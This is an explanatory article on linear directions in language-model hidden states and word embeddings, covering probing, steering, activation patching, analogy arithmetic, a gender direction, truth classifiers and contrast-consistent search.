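# Linear directions for truth, sentiment, space, time and number in language models

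## How studies look for a direction in a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, and many researchers study what information those lists contain. Many studies report that a weighted sum of the numbers recovers facts that nobody labelled in the training text, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable, where a city lies, or what year a person died. The idea behind these reports is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as two claims. The first is that the position of the numbers along a fixed direction measures roughly how strongly a concept is present, and the second is that pushing the numbers along that direction changes the model's output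 to match. They find support for a weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some concepts, and substantial evidence against a strong version, which covers all of them.

Truth has drawn particular attention because a reliable truth direction would let people check a model's statements against its internal state. Much of the work used Llama-2 and Pythia, two model families from 2023 that anyone can download and inspect. Both are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

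### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer computes two updates and adds both to a running total: an attention step carries information over from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token's numbers separately. For layer ℓ,

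h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The running total h for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, also called an activation. It has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model (7 billion parameters) and 8,192 in the largest (70 billion).

Every token has a hidden state at every layer, so a study must choose which tokens and layers to examine. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the hidden state at the full stop ending each true or false sentence, where Llama-2 seemed to gather information about the whole sentence. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) studied places and dates, using the hidden state at the last token of each name.

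A direction θ is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state h. The projection of h onto θ is the weighted sum θ·h = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + …, which measures how far h extends along θ. For a two-way property such as truth, a cut-off is enough, with projections above it counted as true and the rest as false. For a graded property such as latitude or year of death, the projection has to rise in step with the quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that nearly all the earlier evidence for linear representation concerned two-way or categorical properties.

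### Four ways to find a direction

Three of the usual methods start from hidden states whose answers the researcher already has. Logistic regression treats the projection as evidence for a yes and converts it to a probability,

p = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts θ and b to minimise −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], summed over the examples, where y is 1 for a true example and 0 for a false one.

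The difference-in-means direction is the mean hidden state of the true examples minus that of the false ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, so it needs no training. Marks and Tegmark call this method mass-mean probing. To classify new statements of the same kind as the examples, they multiply θ by Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states after subtracting each one's class mean. This tilts the decision boundary to account for other features that vary within each class.

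Graded properties call for regression. Stack n hidden states as the rows of a matrix A and the known values (years, say) in Y. Ridge regression then picks the weights W that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², and the solution has a closed form:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The penalty λ keeps the weights small. With λ = 0 the formula gives ordinary least squares.

Principal component analysis finds directions without using the labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. If true and false statements separate along one of the top components, truth, or something correlated with it, accounts for much of the variation in that dataset. Marks and Tegmark saw this separation in the two larger Llama-2 models on simple, uniform statements. When they used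 the hidden state at the last word instead of the full stop, though, the top components sometimes tracked the word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

### The methods can disagree

In a simplified example, each hidden state has only two numbers. Two true statements have hidden states (3, 1) and (1, −1), and two false ones have (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The mean of the true statements is (2, 0) and the mean of the false ones is (−2, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 0), which points along (1, 0).

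Logistic regression converges to a different direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that, without a penalty and when a line can separate the classes, it converges to the separator with the widest margin. In this example, that direction is (1, −1). The gap between the classes is 2.83 along this direction, scaled to unit length, and 2 along (1, 0). Convergence is very slow, and training from zero weights takes its first step exactly along (1, 0) before turning toward (1, −1), so the result depends on when training stops.

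| Method | Direction | Angle from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 0° |
| Logistic regression, in the limit | (1, −1) | 45° |
| Least squares, labels +1 and −1 | (1, −1) | 45° |
| Ridge regression, λ = 4 | (2, −1) | 27° |
| First principal component | (1, 0.24) | 13°, on the other side |

All five classify the four points perfectly. To see why they differ, suppose the model stores truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature, such as topic, along (1, 1). Each point is then (±2, 0) for truth plus or minus (1, 1) for topic. The direction (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1), so projecting onto it cancels the topic. This makes it a cleaner classifier, but a poor direction for changing a point's truth value. Adding (4, 0) turns each false point into a true one with the same topic. Adding (2, −2) to the false point (−3, −1) gives (−1, −3), which has the right truth value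 but a topic value three times as extreme as any in the data. Marks and Tegmark used a similar picture to explain a weakness of logistic regression, and in most of their experiments the difference-in-means direction moved Llama-2's answers further at similar accuracy.

Their argument assumes that the other feature varies independently of truth. The same four points would also fit if truth lay along (1, −1) and the other feature lay along (1, 1) and tended to be high when statements are true. In that case, the difference in means mixes truth with the other feature, and the separator finds the truth direction. Distinguishing these two explanations requires data in which truth and the other feature vary independently.

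### Scores and held-out data

A linear classifier, or probe, trained on hidden states of 4,096 numbers can fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, unless the points are specially arranged. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a meaningful direction. Researchers hold out some examples, typically a fifth, and score the probe on those.

A common score for two-way properties is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It needs no cut-off. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every negative example ranks above every positive one, which can happen when a probe is tested on data where its cue is reversed. In the example above, the second coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.5, yet the widest-margin direction gives it as much weight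 as the first, so a large weight does not show that a coordinate carries information about the property.

For graded properties the usual score is R squared,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the mean. It gives the share of the variance that the probe accounts for. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and on held-out data a bad probe can fall below that.

### Steering and activation patching

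Reading a direction doesn't change the model's computation, but two other techniques do. One is steering, which replaces the activation h with h + αθ while the model runs, where θ is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change.

Activation patching takes its replacement values from another input. An example in *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first and stores its hidden states, runs the second for comparison, then runs the second again with one hidden state overwritten by its counterpart from the first. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that hidden state carried information that sets the two answers apart. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for the technique, among them causal tracing and interchange intervention. A narrower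 form swaps only the component along a unit-length direction θ and leaves the rest of the hidden state as it was:

h + (θ·h_source − θ·h) θ

To compare interventions, Marks and Tegmark divide the shift each one causes in the model's true-or-false answer by the normal gap between its answers to true and false statements. A result of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one.

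### Decodable, transferable, used

Studies of directions make claims of three strengths. A property is decodable if a probe predicts it on held-out examples better than chance. A direction transfers if the same probe also works, without retraining, on a dataset with other topics or wording. The model uses the direction if changing the hidden state along it changes the output in the expected way.

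Decodability is the easiest evidence to obtain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that probes can score well even on meaningless labels. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its hidden state in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison they built a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, fixed wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probes to predict those tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. A probe can memorise a tag for each word because the hidden state reveals which word it belongs to. Held-out testing does not catch this, because test sentences reuse words from the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity,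 and it can change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer beat its second on real tags by 0.6 points, but the second layer was 5.4 points more selective.

Later studies have adapted the idea. For graded targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reports how much lower a probe's error is on the real values than on randomly shuffled ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the controls by 0.28 AUROC on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

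Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences, as studying truth requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the more basic objection that a high score on a control task may not be due to the probe, since the hidden states may already encode whatever the random labels depend on.

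A probe can detect a property that plays no part in the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data included mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the static word embeddings (pretrained word vectors) that the networks started with. The experimenters also inserted a letter at random into the strings of an artificial language. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but the probe still detected it well above chance.

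Language models are harder to judge because almost any property of a text helps to predict some next word. It is more useful to test whether a given direction affects a given output, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did for birth years in Llama-2-7B in *Pretty Linear Liars*. From 8,000 prompts they fitted one direction by least squares, one by ridge regression, and one by training directly for its effect on the model's answer. They then swapped the component along each direction between the model's representations of two people and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. Least squares fitted the years best, with an error of 0.07 on a scale where guessing the mean scores 1, compared with 0.25 for ridge and 0.69 for the effect-trained direction. The order reversed in the swaps, where least squares left an error of 13.7, the same as no intervention, compared with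 7.1 for ridge and 6.4 for the effect-trained direction.

The cause lies in the formula. Along each principal component, the regression weight equals

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target and σ² its variance. With λ = 0, a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a sliver of chance covariance. Held-out testing exposed the problem in Llama-2, where the least-squares error rose to 0.38 on fresh people. It missed the problem in a small transformer trained on an artificial process: there the least-squares probe stayed about ten times more accurate than ridge on held-out sequences, and interventions along its direction still did almost nothing. Emneby and colleagues therefore choose λ by its effect in interventions.

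*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models trained to count objects, a probe read the count accurately from final-layer hidden states that had no influence on the answer, and poorly from middle-layer states that did influence it. A model can also use a direction only in part. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model from 2024, into thousands of component features. They ranked the features once by alignment with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, while removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%.

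Interventions are the better test of whether a model uses a direction, but they can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that pushing a model's activations along one direction may change several features at once, or work through a pathway the model does not normally use. They also warn that a direction found on one dataset may fail on another.

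## Analogies and vector arithmetic in word embeddings

Researchers reported linear structure in word embeddings years before they looked for truth or geography in the hidden states of large language models. A static word embedding gives each word one vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, that stays the same in every sentence. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". If adding the same vector to many male words gives results near their female counterparts, that vector is a candidate direction for gender.

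### How word2vec and GloVe make vectors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two training methods that became known as word2vec. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. Skip-gram starts from one word and predicts its neighbours up to ten places away, sampling nearer neighbours more often. Neither method has a hidden layer, which made training fast enough to run on 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

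Later work mostly used skip-gram with negative sampling, which replaces the prediction with a yes-or-no question: did this pair of words occur together in the text, or did the program draw it at random? Each word has two vectors, a word vector w for when it is the centre of attention and a context vector c for when it is a neighbour. For each observed pair, training raises

log σ(w·c) + Σ log σ(−w·c′)

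where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over k randomly drawn context words c′. The first term pulls together the vectors of words that occur together, and the second pushes random pairs apart.

This procedure never counts anything, but Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that its ideal solution is a table of counts in compressed form. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, build on their result, which says that with enough dimensions the products satisfy

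w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k, where PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. If each word makes up one in a thousand of the words in a text, one pair in a million would combine them by chance. If the actual rate is ten times that, the PMI is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3.

GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning published in 2014, starts from the counts directly. Let X be the number of times word j appears near word i. As Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, sets out, GloVe picks vectors and word-specific constants b to minimise

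Σ f(X) (w·c + b_i + b_j − log X)²

The weight f(X) equals (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 above that, so rare, noisy pairs matter less and very common ones do not dominate. Both methods produce vectors whose dot products approximate the logarithm of a co-occurrence rate. Users generally keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

### The analogy search and its scores

The king-and-queen result came from a different kind of table. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the input-layer weights of a neural language model and found that a characteristic offset accompanied each relation between words. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result:

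answer = the word d, other than a, b and c, that maximises cos(d, b − a + c)

Here cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With a = man, b = king and c = woman, the search should return "queen". Most of the later criticism concerns the clause "other than a, b and c".

Mikolov, Chen and their co-workers measured the effect with 8,869 semantic questions, on topics such as capitals, currencies and family members, and 10,675 syntactic questions, on topics such as plurals and past tenses. They made lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. For example, 68 pairs of American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. Only exact matches were correct, so synonyms counted as wrong.

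Scores rose with the size of both the vectors and the training text. CBOW vectors of 50 dimensions trained on 24 million words answered 13.4% of the questions correctly, and vectors of 600 dimensions trained on 783 million words answered 50.4%. Those tests covered the 30,000 most frequent words, so a random guess would be right about once in 30,000. CBOW and skip-gram had different strengths. The Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*, lists 24% on semantic and 64% on syntactic questions for CBOW with 640 dimensions, and 55% on semantic questions for skip-gram.

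### Why offsets line up

Nothing in the training objective mentions analogies, so the structure needs an explanation. Pennington's team and Levy and Goldberg offered a similar intuition, based on ratios. "Sleep", "the" and "food" appear near "king" about as often as near "queen", so for these words the ratio of the two rates is close to 1. For "he", "Henry" or "dress" it isn't, and the same words also separate "man" from "woman". The proposal is that for every context word w,

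p(w | king) / p(w | queen) ≈ p(w | man) / p(w | woman)

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, for skip-gram vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly, equal ratios and equal offsets are the same condition. The logarithm of the left-hand ratio is PMI(w, king) − PMI(w, queen). The vectors reproduce PMI up to a constant, which cancels in the subtraction, so this difference equals c_w·(king − queen), where c_w is the context vector of w. Equal ratios therefore mean

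c_w·[(king − queen) − (man − woman)] = 0

for every word w. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the bracket is zero and the two offsets are identical.

The premise holds only approximately in real text. "Bee" appears near "queen" much more often than near "king", but it has no similar skew toward "woman" over "man". Each such exception changes the offset slightly.

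The ratio argument also assumes exact factorisation, but real vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. Arora and colleagues tried to close this gap with a model of text generation in which a hidden topic vector drifts slowly and each word's probability depends on the dot product of its vector with the topic vector. If word vectors point evenly in all directions, the model makes PMI(x, y) roughly proportional to x·y, so a few hundred dimensions can approximate the PMI table. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that real skip-gram vectors do not point evenly in all directions. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, add that the model uses the same vector for a word as both target and context. This would require the PMI table to have no negative eigenvalues, but tables from typical texts do have them.

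#### The conditions in Ethayarajh's theorem

Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for conditions on the four words themselves. They define a co-occurrence shifted PMI,

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and show that, under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as the csPMI of the words rises. Statements about distances thus become statements about counts. An exact analogy is a parallelogram, with king, queen, woman and man at its corners. In a parallelogram opposite sides have equal lengths, so csPMI(king, queen) must equal csPMI(man, woman), and csPMI(king, man) must equal csPMI(queen, woman). The four words must also lie in one plane, a condition that one can check on the co-occurrence table without any vectors.

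The proof makes strong assumptions. The vectors must reproduce the table without error and span the whole space, each context vector must be a scaled copy of the word vector, and every word in the analogy must occur near itself at the same rate. Allen and Hospedales objected to an early version because four points with equal opposite sides need not form a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The current version now requires the points to lie in one plane, but this still allows a crossed shape. For example, the pairs (0,0) → (1,1) and (3,1) → (4,0) lie in one plane, both offsets have length 1.41, and the starting points are 3.16 apart, as are the end points, but the offsets point in different directions. The conditions are therefore necessary but not quite sufficient for an exact analogy.

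Their experiment supports this general account. Across the 14 relations in the Google test set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. Vector arithmetic found 95.4% of the answers for common countries and their capitals, whose names occur together a median of 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia, but 9.2% for countries and currencies, where the median is 19. Rare pairs have noisy counts and vectors, so frequency could explain this difference and part of the correlation.

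#### Paraphrase

Allen and Hospedales define one set of words as a paraphrase of another if the same context words tend to appear around both. On their account, "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that {man, queen} paraphrases {king, woman}, so the words that appear around "man" and "queen" together are much the same as those around "king" and "woman" together.

Addition enters because PMI values add up when words are independent. If "king" and "woman" occur independently of each other, both overall and in the company of a context word c, then

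PMI(c, king) + PMI(c, woman) = log [ p(c | king, woman) / p(c) ]

The sum of the vectors for "king" and "woman" describes the contexts that the two words share, and the same holds for "man" and "queen". If the two pairs paraphrase each other, then king + woman ≈ man + queen. Subtracting the vector for "man" from both sides gives king − man + woman ≈ queen.

"King" and "woman" are not independent, so Allen and Hospedales write the gap between "queen" and king − man + woman as the sum of a paraphrase error and several dependence errors. The dependence errors for {king, woman} and {man, queen} have opposite signs, so they cancel to the extent that "king" and "woman" depend on each other as "man" and "queen" do. On a small corpus, the total error was smaller for "queen" than for the other words they plotted. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the account lacks systematic evidence that the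 mapping holds in practice, and one worked analogy is not enough to show this. Both accounts derive the offset from the statistics of neighbouring words, without requiring any representation of gender or royalty beyond those statistics.

### The barred words

Four made-up vectors show what the search rule can hide. Let the first coordinate stand for royalty and the second for femaleness:

| Word | Vector |
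|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) |
| queen | (5, 2.5) |
| man | (1, 1) |
| woman | (1, 1.5) |

King − man + woman is (5, 1.5). The nearest word is "king", at a distance of 0.5, while "queen" is 1.0 away. Cosine similarity gives the same order, with 0.996 for "king" and 0.985 for "queen". The rule excludes "king", "man" and "woman", so "queen" is the only candidate left and the search counts as a success.

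Real embeddings behave the same way. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) reran the Google test set on word2vec vectors from Google News without the rule against answering with a word from the question, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. The search usually returned the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", and sometimes the third, as in "short is to shorter as new is to new". Linzen (2016) and Schluter (2018) had reported similar drops. The rule also makes some correct answers impossible, since the past tense of "split" is "split" and the capital of Singapore is Singapore.

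In the example above, the offset from "man" to "woman" has the right direction but is too short. Rogers and co-workers and Schluter suggested that short offsets are also part of the problem in real embeddings. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured the offsets and disagreed. They found that two pairs with the same relation have offsets of similar length, about as long as the word vectors themselves, but the offsets don't share a common direction.

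A little geometry shows how much agreement the test demands. Call the offset of the example pair p and the true offset of the pair in question q. Adding p to the starting word gives a point that lies ‖p‖ from the starting word and ‖p − q‖ from the right answer. The right answer is nearer only if

p·q > ‖q‖² / 2

When the offsets have equal lengths, the unrestricted test can succeed only if their cosine exceeds 0.5, which means they point within 60° of each other. In the Google News vectors, even the most regular group of relations that Fournier and colleagues tested, grammatical endings, had a mean cosine of 0.295, or about 73°. At that angle the test will usually fail, even if the offsets are similar enough in direction to be useful.

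Excluding the input words from the search can inflate scores on the standard analogy test, because a word's nearest neighbour is often the right answer whatever offset one adds. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) showed this in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* with deliberately irrelevant questions such as "man is to apple as woman is to what?", to which the search returned "apples". Across 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, adding the offset from "man" to "woman" to the first word found the second 22% of the time, and 76% of the time for plurals. The vectors for "man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so the offset barely moves the starting point and the search returns a nearby word.

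### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues asked whether the test or the embeddings were at fault. They distinguished two properties of a set of offsets, which an example with made-up coordinates can illustrate. Suppose France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Paris at (4, 0) and Beijing at (4, 1). The offsets from each country to its own capital are both (4, 0), with a cosine of 1. Swapping the capitals changes the offsets to (4, 1) from France to Beijing and (4, −1) from China to Paris, but their cosine is still 0.88. Most of the agreement here comes from countries being in one region and capitals in another.

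The offset concentration of a relation is the average cosine between its offsets. Pairing consistency measures how well these cosines separate from the cosines obtained after shuffling the second words within the relation. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 means that the offsets of the true pairs are no more parallel than those of random pairings of the same words. A country–capital relation with this score doesn't link France to Paris any more than to other capitals.

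They applied both measures to the Google News vectors on BATS (the Bigger Analogy Test Set), which has 40 relations of 50 word pairs each. The relations are inflectional (grammatical forms such as plurals), derivational (new words formed from old ones), encyclopedic (such as capitals and animal sounds) or lexicographic (such as synonyms and antonyms).

| Relations | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency | Accuracy, input words barred | Accuracy, input words allowed |
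|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 6.3% | 0.6% |

Every group scores above chance on pairing consistency, so the embeddings encode relations as approximate offsets, though the strength varies widely. Grammatical endings have a clear common direction, while for encyclopedic relations shuffling removes only about a seventh of the concentration. Pairing consistency ranks encyclopedic relations below derivational ones, the reverse of their order by accuracy. Encyclopedic accuracy doesn't fall when the search allows input words, probably because some BATS questions, including some that ask for a country's language, have an input word as the correct answer.

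The starting vectors in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scored 0.651 on inflectional relations, 0.732 on derivational relations and 0.513 on encyclopedic relations. They show almost no pair-specific regularity for encyclopedic relations such as that between a country and its capital.

The distinction matters for the difference-in-means directions used on hidden states. The average offset over a set of pairs equals the mean of the second words minus the mean of the first words, so shuffling the pairs doesn't change it. In the example above, the average offset is (4, 0) however the capitals and countries are paired. Such a direction can therefore separate capitals from countries perfectly and carry no information about which capital belongs to which country.

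Other simple operations can also represent a relation about as accurately as a shift. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) represented each relation in GloVe vectors by one fixed shift, by a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and by a general matrix. Averaged over the Google relations, the shift mapped 78.2% of first words to the right second word, the rotation 76.1% and the general matrix 79.8%. There were too few true pairs to fit the two matrices directly, so Ethayarajh fitted them to imitate the shift on 2,000 randomly chosen words. The similar accuracies therefore show that a matrix can reproduce a shift, but they give little reason to think that the embedding stores relations as rotations.

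### A gender direction and the dispute over it

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used the offsets between several word pairs to find a single direction for gender. They took ten pairs from the Google News vectors, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and ran principal component analysis on the ten differences. The first component, which they named the gender direction, accounted for most of the variation, far more than it did for ten random vectors. Projecting any word's vector onto this direction gives the word a gender score, even if it has no counterpart of the other gender.

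They also ranked occupations by their projection onto the plain she–he difference. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. Ten crowd workers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections (1 means the same order). Projections in a GloVe embedding built from web pages had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those from the news vectors, so the pattern does not depend on one corpus or training method.

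"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?", by Bolukbasi and colleagues, takes its title from a biased analogy in word embeddings and gives a procedure for removing the bias. For words that should be neutral, the procedure subtracts the component along the gender direction, so that "nurse" ends up equally close to "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that gender associations can still be recovered after this step. If so, the gender direction held only part of the gender information in the vectors.

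The title analogy, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", has not held up well as evidence. The usual method excludes words in the question from the possible answers, and when Nissim and colleagues removed that rule, the answer became "computer programmer". Removing it also changes the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" from "gynecologist" to "doctor". They also describe a team that accidentally reversed a query about race and still found stereotyped examples by choosing among the top results. Zhang and colleagues point out that "homemaker" and "computer programmer" have a cosine similarity of 0.50 in these vectors, so "homemaker" may appear simply because it is a near neighbour, as "apples" did.

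The evidence for the gender direction itself is stronger. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between gender pairs are not parallel, which they attribute to pairs carrying different biases, words having several meanings ("to grandfather a regulation") and noisy counts. Still, the pairs clearly share something, since Zhang and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.5 between the ten differences, while randomly chosen word pairs average 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.09.

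Despite what the ten gender pairs share, a word's score can depend on which pair is used. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions with each pair separately, and only about a quarter of the professions kept the same sign for all ten. With she–he, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. The measures also did poorly on words with a known gender. For male and female animal names such as "lion" and "lioness", the projection's agreement with the true gender averaged 0.42 over the ten pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

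Their test used one pair at a time, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten to average out such quirks. The objection therefore applies more to the occupation ranking, which used only she–he, than to the combined direction. The choice of those ten pairs is still unexplained. Occupations also have small projections on the combined direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, so a modest change in the direction can flip the sign of a word's projection. The direction can therefore be a poor guide to a single word even if it describes a group of words reliably.

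### Analogies from counts alone

Levy and Goldberg built word vectors without a neural network. They gave each word a vector with one coordinate for every possible context word, and set each coordinate to the PMI of the two words, calculated from counts. Lee reports that these vectors solve analogies with the same arithmetic. The distance between two offsets equals the mismatch between the co-occurrence ratios, summed over all context words, so the offsets are closer when the ratios are closer.

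Patterns in which words appear near each other can produce approximate vector offsets for relations. These offsets are strong for grammar and weak for most facts about the world. Later researchers also decoded geographic coordinates and dates from static word vectors, so a linear direction for such a property in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model has learned more than word statistics.

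## Reading truth value from hidden states

Truth is a property of whole statements, so a table with one vector per word doesn't represent it. But a language model has a hidden state at the end of every statement it reads, and in 2022 and 2023 two groups asked whether they could tell from that state if the statement was true. One group trained a classifier on labelled statements, while the other tried to do without labels.

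### A classifier trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model needs the truth value of one sentence to predict the next. For example, a correction is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth", whereas text about other planets is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun". A model can still write falsehoods because it picks one word at a time and may reach a point, such as "Pluto is the smallest", where few true endings remain.

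Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled sentence templates with values from a table and made false versions by using a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

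The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. With OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, it averaged 71% accuracy at the best of the five layers they tried, compared with 50% for guessing. With Llama-2-7B it averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. They picked the best layers using these same scores, which biases the averages slightly upward. The same network trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older model, scored 54%, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples, also gave 54%.

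The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT wrote itself. It scored 64% at OPT's best layer for this test and tended to label plausible sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell raised the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value they chose using a separate 30% of the sentences, and the score rose to 71%.

They also compared the classifier with the probability that OPT assigned to each sentence. OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%. This comparison covers only a handful of chosen sentences that differ in length and wording.

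The classifier was not linear, so its success does not establish a truth direction, but a linear classifier does about as well on the same statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.96 for both kinds of classifier in Llama 3.1 8B, though the scores fell as the wording became less familiar.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels record what people take to be true, so a probe trained on them may learn to predict human judgement, including its mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a five-step method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

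1. Answer each yes-or-no question both ways, which gives a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both texts and take the hidden state at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Turn each hidden state h into a probability of being true, p = σ(θ·h + b).
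5. Adjust θ and b to minimise the following loss, averaged over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises a pair whose probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Some example values show why the loss needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
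| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could minimize the consistency term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything, and the confidence term alone by outputting 0 for everything. For a new question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers yes if the result exceeds 0.5.

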